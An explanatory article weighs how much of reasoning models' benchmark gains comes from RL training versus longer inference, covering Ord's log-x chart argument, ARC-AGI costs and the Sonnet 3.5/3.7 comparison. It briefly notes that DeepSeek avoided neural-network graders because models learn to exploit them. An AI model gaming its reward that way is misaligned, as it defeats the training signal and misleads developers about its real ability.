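# Separating gains from RL training and from longer inference in reasoning models

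## Training compute, thinking compute and why the difference matters

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing before it gives its answer. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in September 2024, and the other leading developers soon followed. Scores on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming have climbed quickly since then. But developers gave these models a new kind of training at the same time as the models began to write far more text on each problem. The developer pays for the training once, while the extra text costs money every time anyone uses the model. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from each.

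### How developers make a reasoning model

Language models read and write tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. In pre-training, the first stage of building a model, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the result is a base model, which has learned a great deal and can continue almost any text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the full training took 2.788 million processor-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.

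Developers then use post-training to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and since 2024 they have also used it to teach reasoning. They do this with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, and an algorithm reinforces whatever led to success. OpenAI has published little about how it did this for o1, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's procedure in detail. The paper's clearest example is the experimental model R1-Zero, because DeepSeek applied RL directly to the V3 base model without first training it on worked solutions.

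At each training step R1-Zero received 32 questions and made 16 separate attempts at each. Such an attempt is known as a rollout. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one; for a programming problem, it ran the code against test cases. A second reward went to attempts that put the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The algorithm then scored each attempt against the other fifteen at the same question:

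advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable, within limits on how much a single update can change the model. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, their rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from them. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

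A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. DeepSeek rewarded the outcome and the layout, but not the content of the reasoning. It also avoided using a second neural network to grade these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders. R1-Zero's reasoning still changed during training, with answers growing steadily longer and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" becoming five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy on the hardest problems in one mathematics collection rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier ones reached 90–95% early in training and stayed there.

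Longer chains of thought can help because a model of a given design does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so more tokens mean more computation. Everything the model has written also becomes input for what it writes next, so it can record an intermediate result, detect an error, or abandon one approach and try another. Developers call this "thinking", and the computation a model uses while working on a task is inference compute. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher whose essays started much of the dispute, compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university. He compared inference compute to the time the employee then has for a particular report, which might be ten minutes or a thousand.

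RL training complicates the distinction between training and thinking compute because it consists largely of the model writing out attempts. This is much the same kind of computation as the model later does for customers. It counts as training compute because the developer runs it once and its effects stay in the weights.

### The models and tests in the dispute

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, compared the new model with GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. On a selective mathematics exam, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Unless otherwise stated, OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum thinking setting for these comparisons, so the headline figures already include a large amount of inference compute. Sampling more answers raised the score further without changing the weights. Taking the most common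 of 64 answers gave 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers gave 93%. The announcement also included two charts showing that accuracy rises both with more RL training and with more thinking.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August of that year. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), takes o3 to have had about ten times as much RL training as o1. He thinks another tenfold increase for GPT-5 would fit its results, though OpenAI has not published the figure. As of December 2026 the leading reasoning models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

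Five benchmarks, or standard tests, supply most of the evidence:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a fifteen-question exam for strong high-school students. Every answer is a number, which makes marking automatic. Some researchers use the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam in the same style.
- MATH is a collection of competition problems in five grades of difficulty, of which level 5 is the hardest.
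- GPQA Diamond consists of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, pitched at people with doctorates in those fields.
- ARC-AGI tests whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Its early versions use puzzles on coloured grids, and ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive environments.
- FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, contains original mathematics problems that run up to research difficulty.

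Current models score close to the maximum on several of these benchmarks. OpenAI said in 2024 that MATH no longer separated the best models. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that gets nearly everything right can show little further gain from any source, so older results from 2024 and 2025 are often more useful for separating the effects of RL training from those of longer inference.

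### Paying once and paying every time

The cost of a model over its working life has two parts:

total cost = training cost + number of queries × cost per query

RL training adds to training compute. It does not make the model larger, so the compute needed per token stays about the same, but a longer chain of thought uses more tokens and raises the compute per query. Ord estimates that in the first generation of reasoning models, RL raised total training compute by about 1%, while the best scores needed about 30 times as much inference compute.

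Suppose a base model costs $100 million to train and 0.1 cents per query, and the reasoning model built from it costs $101 million to train and 3 cents per query.

| Queries over the model's life | Total cost, base model | Total cost, reasoning model | Share of the reasoning model's cost that goes on queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100.0 million | $101.0 million | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | $101 million | $131 million | 23% |
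| 100 billion | $200 million | $3,101 million | 97% |

At a million queries, the extra thinking costs $29,000, too little to change the rounded total. At about 34 million queries, it overtakes the extra million dollars spent on RL training, while the base model would have cost only about $34,000 to serve. At 100 billion queries, the base model would have cost as much to serve as it did to train, and the reasoning model costs more than fifteen times as much as the base model in total. That last row is the realistic one for a popular product. Ord points out that the leading developers were already spending more on running their models than on training them.

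The 1% is a rough guess, but DeepSeek published enough to check it for one model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a total of 147,000 processor-hours, costing $294,000, for R1-Zero, R1 and data preparation. That adds about 5% to the 2.788 million hours for V3. Using 5% instead of 1% in the example raises the total in the last row from $3,101 million to $3,105 million. RL has taken a larger share of training since then. Ord reads a chart from xAI as showing that the company's Grok 4 had used about as much computation for RL as for pre-training by July 2025. Even if the training cost in the example doubled, queries would still cost far more than training in the last row, at $3 billion against $200 million.

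The factor of 30 is more doubtful, because the table applies it to every query. Most questions do not need that much thought, and users can often choose how much the model does. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for instance, has five reasoning levels, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), a news report from DeepLearning.AI. If only one query in ten used the long chain of thought, the average cost per query would rise by a factor of 3.9, and the total in the last row would be $491 million. That is still about two and a half times the base model's $200 million, and nearly all of the increase comes from thinking. The example also assumes constant prices, whereas Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues against Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast.

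### What depends on the answer

A developer pays for gains from training mostly up front, as with software, and each additional customer adds only a small expense. Gains from longer thinking are more like manufacturing, because the developer pays for them with every use. Ord stresses in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that higher volume cannot make up for this recurring cost. The supply of chips is also a constraint. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord calculates that if a new model needs 100 times the inference compute per task, the same chips can run only 1% as many tasks at once.

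The difference affects what customers pay. If training makes a model better, everyone who uses it benefits at roughly the old cost. If the improvement comes from longer thinking, the best performance goes to whoever will pay for it, and Ord notes that OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the versions that think the most. Customers can at least choose when to pay for more thinking, and can spend a thousand times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple request, whereas a larger pre-trained model costs more to run on every request.

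The difference perhaps matters most to forecasters. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Forecasters who extend the faster trend need to know what has been driving it. Gains from better training could continue for as long as developers can afford more training and it keeps improving the models. Gains from longer thinking have separate limits, including what users will pay and how long they will wait. The source of the gains also affects what a forecast of "human-level AI" would mean in practice. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord imagined a system that would cost a dollar an hour to run if its abilities came from pre-training, and $10,000 an hour if the same abilities came from inference. The figures are illustrative, and he expects such costs to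 fall over time, but the first system would transform the labour market, while the second might change little at first.

The difference also matters for regulation, because the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ord argues that, with heavy use of inference compute, a model trained below such a threshold could perform as well as one trained above it.

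R1-Zero gained 62 points on the 2024 AIME during RL training, rising from 15.6% to 77.9%, and o1 led GPT-4o by 62 points on the same exam. The published scores alone don't show how many of those points came from better training and how many from more thinking, because the two grew together. R1-Zero's answers lengthened throughout its training. DeepSeek at first capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens, about 25,000 words. After step 8,200 it doubled the cap, and accuracy and length both jumped. A model with the same weights and a tight limit on length would presumably have scored lower, and the untrained base model might have gained little from a higher limit.

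## What a chart with a logarithmic compute axis shows

Both charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement have logarithmic horizontal axes, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. Accuracy appears to rise in a straight line on both, which could be mistaken for steady returns. Ord proposed the name "log-x charts" in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (January 2025), an essay on the website of the research organisation Forethought, because he thought many people were misreading them.

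### From straight line to S-curve

A straight line on a log-x chart has the equation

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where a is the score at one unit of compute and b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. Suppose one unit is a dollar's worth of compute per task, a is 0 and b is 25. The model then scores 25% at $10 a task, 50% at $100 and 75% at $1,000.

On an ordinary axis 10 centimetres long that ends at $1,000, the $10 result from that data sits one millimetre from the left edge and the $100 result one centimetre from it. The curve rises to 50% in the first centimetre and gains another 25 points over the remaining nine. A logarithmic axis spaces the three results evenly, so the same data look like a steady climb. Each additional percentage point raises the cost by about 10%, so going from 25% to 26% adds 96 cents, while going from 74% to 75% adds $88.

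The straight line can't continue past $10,000, where it reaches 100%. A score that starts near 0 and ends near 100% has to rise slowly, then faster, then slowly again, which gives an S-curve. In a simple version, more compute multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rather than adding directly to the score. If each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds, the S-curve and the straight line compare as follows.

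| Cost per task | Straight line | S-curve | Odds on the S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0% | 10% | 1 to 9 |
| $10 | 25% | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| $100 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| $1,000 | 75% | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| $10,000 | 100% | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| $100,000 | 125% | 96% | 27 to 1 |

The two agree in the middle because the slope of this S-curve is proportional to score × (1 − score), which changes little there. This product is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.21 at 30% or 70%, but less than 0.05 at 95%. Plotting the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, instead of the score would turn the whole S into a straight line. Real curves are often less symmetrical, and some level off well below 100%.

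The flat top is easy to find in current results. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the coloured-grid puzzles, at both its High and Max reasoning settings, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), records that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The extra thinking therefore had almost no room to improve the score.

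### The o3 preview on ARC-AGI

Readers are more used to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as the standard chart of Moore's law, on which the number of transistors on a chip rises in a straight line. Ord points out that such a line makes exponential progress look steady. A straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis makes progress look better than it is, because the compute required grows exponentially. Computer scientists usually take such growth as a sign that a problem, or at least the current approach to it, is intractable. It is also typical of brute force, and Ord notes that sampling many answers from a model produces a similar line. He guessed that o1 did better than that, but he couldn't check because OpenAI had left the numbers off its compute axes.

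His main case was a preview version of o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024. The best o1 result on ARC-AGI-1 had been about 32%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports what the preview did on 100 puzzles that the foundation had kept from general release. The figures per puzzle, with costs at the price the foundation now uses, were these:

| | Cheaper setting | Expensive setting |
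|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost | $27 | $4,560 |
| Time | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The expensive setting solved about twelve more puzzles and cost $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 for each extra puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord compared the text the model wrote for a single puzzle to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and said his ten-year-old could solve a puzzle in a couple of minutes.

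Dividing the tokens by the attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings, so the extra money bought more attempts of the same length rather than a longer chain of thought. According to Ord, the system then took the most common answer. The result is evidence about inference compute in general, but only weak evidence about the effect of a model thinking for longer in one attempt.

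The dollar figures are also less certain than they look, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. Ord's essay put the expensive setting at about $3,000 a puzzle. In a thread that April, Ord (2025) reported that ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the cheaper setting from $20 to $200, which implied about $30,000 for the expensive one. ARC Prize has since repriced both settings at the rate for o3-pro, a later OpenAI product, which brings them back near the original estimates. The token counts did not change in either revision.

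Ord objected to the excitement because nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost. A better model has a higher curve, or one further to the left, while more compute per task only moves a model along its existing curve. The o3 preview's low-compute setting used more than ten times as much inference compute as o1's low-compute setting, and its high-compute setting used more than a thousand times as much. Because the two sets of points did not overlap, the published chart could not show how much of the jump came from a better model and how much from more inference compute. Ord thought o3 was probably better for the money, but considered the chart weak evidence.

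Training on the benchmark also complicates the comparison, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles but had not done so with o1. The o3 that OpenAI later released was a different model, which had not trained on the puzzles directly and had less compute available per task. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Those scores are well above o1's, so part of the improvement was real, but they don't show how much of the drop from 76% or 88% came from the different model, the smaller compute budget or the lack of direct training on the puzzles.

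### What the puzzles cost in 2026

Ord forecast that costs would fall about fourfold a year, because better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year and compute itself was getting about 1.4 times cheaper. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes five years. His best guess was that AI would beat 88% at human-level cost in less than six years, and he was confident that it would take years. On this view, OpenAI had shown a level of performance that would not be available at human-level cost until about 2030.

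In February 2026, about fourteen months after the preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. It beat the preview's best score at roughly one nine-thousandth of the cost, and about a tenth of what a person charges. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows that by November 2026 leading models routinely scored 98.5%.

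The factor of nine thousand overstates the trend, because a thousand attempts and a vote was a wasteful way to gain twelve points. Compared with the preview's cheaper setting, the cost fell about fiftyfold while the score rose by 22 points. The forecast fourfold annual decline would have given a factor of five, so it was much too cautious for this benchmark. However, developers also had another year to train on puzzles of this kind, so costs on less familiar tasks may have fallen more slowly.

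Ord's essay also describes what real progress would look like on a log-x chart, and the Gemini result meets part of that description. He would be more impressed by a steeper slope or a higher plateau than by a shift to the left, which he thinks little of because it only divides an exponential compute requirement by a constant. His example of a steeper slope comes from alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program ignore lines of play that can't affect its choice. This halves the exponent in the compute required, which doubles the slope. He also cites a chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on which human researchers improved more steeply with extra time than the models of 2024 did.

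The two preview results allow a rough check on whether Gemini 3.1 Pro only reached the same curve at lower cost. From the cheaper preview setting to the more expensive one, the odds of success rose from 3.1 to 1 to 7 to 1, or about 44% for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the preview would have needed about $1 billion a puzzle to reach 98%. This estimate is unreliable because it rests on only two points, and three or four more correct puzzles at the expensive setting would cut it to about $5 million. On either figure, Gemini 3.1 Pro's curve was higher at any cost per puzzle a customer could afford.

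### Are the returns poor?

Ord had made a similar complaint about pre-training a week earlier, in his essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Developers measure pre-training by loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. In OpenAI's 2020 study of language models, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. If accuracy is defined as 1 ÷ loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. This power law grows more slowly than an exponential, but Ord doubts most computer scientists would call a problem with an exponent of 20 tractable.

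In the same essay, Ord gives a good reason to be careful with that conclusion. OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and about 70 times as much again for GPT-4. By the formula, each step cut the loss by only about a fifth. Users still found GPT-3 far better than GPT-2, and Ord agrees. He concludes that technical measures of quality scale very poorly with resources, but real-world effects may scale much better.

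A percentage score on a benchmark is no more natural a unit than loss. Its slope on a log-x chart depends partly on which problems the benchmark includes. If all the problems needed about the same amount of compute, the score would rise from near 0 to near 100% within a narrow range of compute. If their difficulty were spread over many orders of magnitude, the same model would produce a long, shallow line. Equal gains in score can also differ greatly in value. Going from 50% to 51% hardly matters, but going from 98% to 99% halves the errors. In a job of 50 steps that must all be right, with independent errors, that raises the chance of success from 36% to 61%. So the last points, which take the most compute, may well be the ones customers most want.

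Thresholds weaken the case further. Some problems need solving only once. A mathematician who has a proof doesn't have to pay for it again, and a company can sell a new drug for years. For such problems the cost of thinking behaves like the cost of training. How much is worth paying then depends on the value of success. On the straight part of a log-x chart, with b now written as a probability, an extra dollar spent when the bill has reached C raises the chance of success by b ÷ (2.3 × C). If success is worth V, the spending pays until

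C = b × V ÷ 2.3

With b at 0.25, as in the example above, that is 11% of the value of a solution, provided that the chance of success at that point is better than 11%. A $5 puzzle then justifies about 54 cents of compute, and a $10 million problem about $1.1 million. Logarithmic returns are therefore quite acceptable for the larger problem, though hopeless for the puzzle. But spending more on the larger problem helps only if the model's curve keeps rising until the model can solve it, and if someone can recognise the right answer.

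More thinking can sometimes lower the total cost. On the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% for $38,166 at its low effort setting and 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest when it could carry forward only its own notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The highest setting probably cost less because the model considered its moves more carefully and so needed fewer of them. This seems to be an exception, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes curves that typically flatten as thinking time increases.

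Another reply to Ord is that prices are falling. If costs fall fourfold a year, a fixed budget moves about 0.6 of a tenfold step to the right each year, and a line with a b of 25 gains 15 points a year at no extra expense, because the exponential fall in the price of compute cancels the exponential rise in the amount needed. Ord accepts that progress over time has been impressive, but he answers that better algorithms have so far reduced the cost by a constant factor each year without changing how it grows. He adds that such improvements must eventually run out, though he guesses that more than a factor of a thousand remains.

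He restated the position in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), where readers of the essays could question him. In his view, scaling compute for pre-training, RL or inference is inefficient on most standard measures. Each kind of scaling needs exponentially growing inputs to deliver steady gains, so each can last only for a limited time. New methods may replace old ones as their gains run out, as has happened with Moore's law, but he does not count on them arriving on schedule. He expects scaling's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

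Ben West, one of those readers, replied that the value of the models might be growing exponentially too. He pointed to an OpenAI post with graphs showing the company's compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. If more compute causes revenue to grow at that rate, the spending makes economic sense even if the benchmark curves look poor. Ord did not believe that compute was causing the revenue growth. That would make revenue almost exactly proportional to compute, and he found it hard to believe that such a simple relationship had held through changes in products, competitors and training methods. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. A few years of compute and revenue rising together can't show which explanation is right. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he had suggested the better test of looking at how much revenue rises when a developer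 multiplies its compute by ten. If revenue rises only fivefold each time, investors will eventually stop paying.

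## Splitting the gain between a base model and its first reasoning version

OpenAI's published results gave no way to compare o1 and the o3 preview at the same cost. In October 2025, Ord used two Anthropic models for a fairer test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was Anthropic's first reasoning model. Ord assumed that the company had made it by applying reasoning training to the October 2024 release of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which had no thinking mode. Users can run Sonnet 3.7 with different limits on its thinking, or with thinking switched off, so the same weights can be tested at several output lengths. Epoch AI had already run both models on its benchmarks and recorded how many tokens they generated.

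### The gap and the climb

Ord's method has five steps, which he repeated for three benchmarks:

1. Plot Sonnet 3.7's score against the average number of tokens it wrote, with one point for each thinking setting and a logarithmic token axis.
2. Fit a straight line to those points.
3. Add Sonnet 3.5 to the chart as a single point.
4. Measure how far the line passes above that point. This is the RL boost, the gain in score from RL training when the number of tokens stays the same.
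5. Measure how far the line climbs from there to the longest thinking setting. This is the inference boost, the further gain from letting the trained model write more.

On MATH level 5, the line passes 6 points above Sonnet 3.5 and then rises another 28, so longer thinking accounts for 28 of the 34 points gained.

| Benchmark | RL boost | Inference boost | Share from inference | Increase in tokens |
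|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% | 30 times |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% | more than 10 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% | about 30 times |

Ord's essay does not give the increase in tokens for the Mock AIME, but Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* puts the slope of the same line at 60 points per hundredfold increase in tokens. At that rate, a 45-point gain takes about 30 times as many tokens.

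The slopes also show how much text the RL boost would save. On MATH the line rises about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so a 6-point boost equals the gain from roughly doubling the tokens. Sonnet 3.7 could therefore have matched Sonnet 3.5 with about half as much text. It would have needed about a quarter less text on the Mock AIME and at least three quarters less on GPQA Diamond.

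The percentages depend on how much the model thinks. If the MATH comparison had stopped at 10 times the tokens instead of 30, the inference boost would have been 19 points and its share 76%. At twice the tokens, the two boosts would have been about equal. Ord's 82% therefore describes Sonnet 3.7 at its highest thinking setting. With little thinking, the total gain is smaller and a larger share of it comes from training.

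### Why an earlier estimate gave about half

Anson Ho and Arden Berg had used the same two models a few months earlier, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), and concluded that training and longer thinking had contributed about equally. They measured the gains in equivalent pre-training compute rather than percentage points. For each family of models, they fitted an S-curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores, and used it to estimate how much more compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the reasoning model. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. The estimate for the two Claude models was around ten times, with a range of one to a hundred.

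To divide that gain, Ho and Berg compared Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 3.7 with thinking switched off. They attributed the difference to training and the rest of the gain to thinking. Because the two gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

Even with thinking switched off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5 because it still worked through problems in its visible answer. Extended thinking then multiplied the length by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg mentioned the extra text as a source of uncertainty but did not correct for it. Ord's method corrects for it by reading the line at the length of Sonnet 3.5's answers.

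Ord's slopes give a rough idea of how much this matters. If Sonnet 3.7 with thinking off lies on his lines, its gain over Sonnet 3.5 is the RL boost plus whatever two to three times the tokens would add. Ho and Berg credited all of that gain to training, which changes the shares as follows.

| Benchmark | Training's share at equal tokens | Training's share if everything gained with thinking off counts |
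|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 18% | 34–44% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37% | 50–67% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 8% | 27–37% |

The average over the three benchmarks rises from 21% to between 37% and 49%. So the two estimates differ mostly in how the extra text is classified, and the different unit of measurement may explain the rest.

Ord's classification is better for questions about cost, because customers pay for every token, whether or not Anthropic labels it as thinking. It also counts longer answers as part of the reason RL-trained models beat their base models on mathematics and science even with thinking switched off, which weakens the common argument that this lead shows RL makes models smarter. But RL taught the model to write longer answers, and the split between RL and longer inference depends on which is added first.

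### Weak points in the measurement

Anthropic has not confirmed that Sonnet 3.5 was the starting point for Sonnet 3.7. Ho and Berg thought it plausible because Anthropic described Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Sonnet 3.5. Ord replies that if this assumption is wrong, the error would strengthen his conclusion. If Anthropic also improved the model in other ways between the two releases, those improvements would raise Sonnet 3.7's line, and the gap would overstate the gain from RL.

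I think that reply works against the most likely error, but it does not cover all of them.

Sonnet 3.5 was a finished product that had already undergone post-training. If that post-training included RL on mathematics or code, Ord's charts include those gains in the base model's performance and understate the RL boost.

The estimate of the RL boost also depends on very little data. Each chart has only one data point for Sonnet 3.5, and a few questions can move it. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the 9-point gap is about 18 questions. Epoch AI's Mock AIME covers two years of exams, and 4 points there is one or two questions. Sonnet 3.7 also wrote at least twice as much as Sonnet 3.5 at every setting, so Ord had to extend each line beyond the data to shorter answers.

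That extension is riskiest on the Mock AIME, where Sonnet 3.5 scored close to zero and a straight line cannot continue for long. Ord accepts that an S-curve is probably more accurate there, but says that whichever S-curve he fits, the RL boost remains much smaller than the inference boost, both in points and in proportion.

The choice of curve could noticeably change the estimated split. Suppose Sonnet 3.5 scored 7% (an invented figure) and the straight line passes through 11%, 4 points higher. An S-curve that agrees with the line at 20%, 50% and 80% flattens towards the bottom and passes through 14% instead. The RL boost then grows from 4 points to 7, and the share from longer thinking falls from 92% to about 86%. If the gains on the S-curve are measured in log-odds, which give more weight to gains near zero, that share is about 73%. Longer thinking still contributes most of the gain, but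 the 92% is much less certain than the 82% for MATH.

How a researcher keeps answers short matters even more. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, tested an open model with 32 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained on R1's written reasoning. They either let the model think as usual until it reached the token limit and then made it answer at once, or filled in a dummy thinking section so that it went straight to its solution. With 700 tokens per problem on AMC 2023, a competition easier than the AIME, the model scored 28.9% with thinking and 51.3% without it. That 22-point difference, with the same weights, is more than twice Ord's largest RL boost. Ord's charts use the average length of the answers, which should avoid the worst of this problem, but a version of Sonnet 3.7 trained to be brief might well have scored above his line.

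At high token limits, adding more tokens can stop helping. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes tests of two open reasoning models on 60 AIME problems, with limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

Accuracy in *When More Thinking Hurts* peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a similar peak across several open models, although the models' most common answer kept improving with length. Sonnet 3.7's scores kept rising over the range Ord plotted. For a model with an earlier peak, the inference boost would depend on whether its longest setting fell before or after that peak.

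### Repeats on open models

Ord says the obvious next test is to look at models from other companies. Ho and Berg could not include Alibaba's Qwen models or DeepSeek's models because there were too few results to fit a curve for pre-training compute. Ord's method doesn't need that curve, only a base model, its reasoning version and their scores at known lengths. Several research groups have published at least part of that for open models.

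Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) provide the closest match in *L1*. They used RL to train a small model to follow instructions on how many tokens to think for, so they could compare it with its non-reasoning ancestor at equal length without cutting answers short. The L1-Exact version aims for the stated number, while L1-Max treats it as an upper limit.

| Model | Average tokens | AIME | MATH | AMC | Olympiad problems | Average score |
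|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, no reasoning training | 752 | 7.7% | 73.4% | 47.5% | 35.4% | 41.0% |
| L1-Exact | 758 | 9.2% | 70.6% | 49.7% | 35.5% | 41.2% |
| L1-Max | 720 | 11.9% | 78.3% | 55.9% | 38.5% | 46.2% |

The boost at equal length is therefore between 0 and 5 points, about the size Ord found for MATH and the Mock AIME. Aggarwal and Welleck also found that L1's score rose linearly with the logarithm of its output length. But the training between the two models included RL and distillation, in which a model learns from text that another model wrote, so even the 5 points are not all due to RL. *BudgetThinker* (2025), which presents another method for keeping a model within a token limit, reports a cleaner comparison in which a version with RL beat one trained only on worked examples at every limit tested.

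Other open models gained much from RL without writing more. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, trained a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights on 7,500 MATH problems. Its score on 500 other MATH problems rose from 62.6% to 74.8%, while its answers did not become noticeably longer. By Ord's method, almost all of those 12 points would count as RL boost. Training the base model on its own correct answers raised its score by less than a point, but training it on the RL model's answers raised it to 74.2%, so RL had produced better answers. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that RL often shortens answers, especially early in training, without making them less accurate.

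These results show that gains from RL do not always come largely from longer inference. Kim and colleagues used a small model on problems it could mostly solve already, where longer reasoning probably could not help much. On harder problems, length and accuracy have tended to rise together. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes the RL training of a model with 7 billion weights, during which the developers raised the limit on each attempt from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. Within 500 training steps of that change, the average answer grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 55% to 62%. Both then levelled off. At the slope Ord measured for Sonnet 3.7 on the Mock AIME, that much extra text would add about 6 points, nearly the whole gain, though the slope for this model may be different.

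Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a cleaner pair, because they applied RL directly to a Qwen base model with 4 billion weights and removed test problems from the training set. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the average answer length doubled from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. Ord's straight line would attribute 9 points, essentially the whole gain, to the longer answers. An S-curve of the same steepness would attribute only about 4 points to them, roughly half the gain, because the model started so near the bottom of the curve.

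The same researchers also found that some of the gain needed no training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%. They also let the base model write but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. This raised the score to 18.4% and lengthened the answers to 6,217 tokens, which accounted for most of the extra length.

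DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a much larger pair of open models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave both models the same total number of tokens and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, which let V3 use its tokens on many short attempts. The two models scored about the same on 500 MATH problems, but R1 led on the 2024 AIME and led by more on the 2025 exam. The researchers could not tell whether R1 was better at harder problems or whether V3 had stayed closer on the 2024 exam because that exam's problems had leaked into the training data. People had found the 2025 exam easier, which suggests a leak. V3 is also an imperfect base model because DeepSeek trained it partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model, as Ho and Berg note, so the comparison may understate what reasoning training added.

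In its 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI agreed that the gains from RL come largely with longer chains of thought. It also pointed out that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, so some of the thirtyfold increase in tokens may have been specific to a first attempt.

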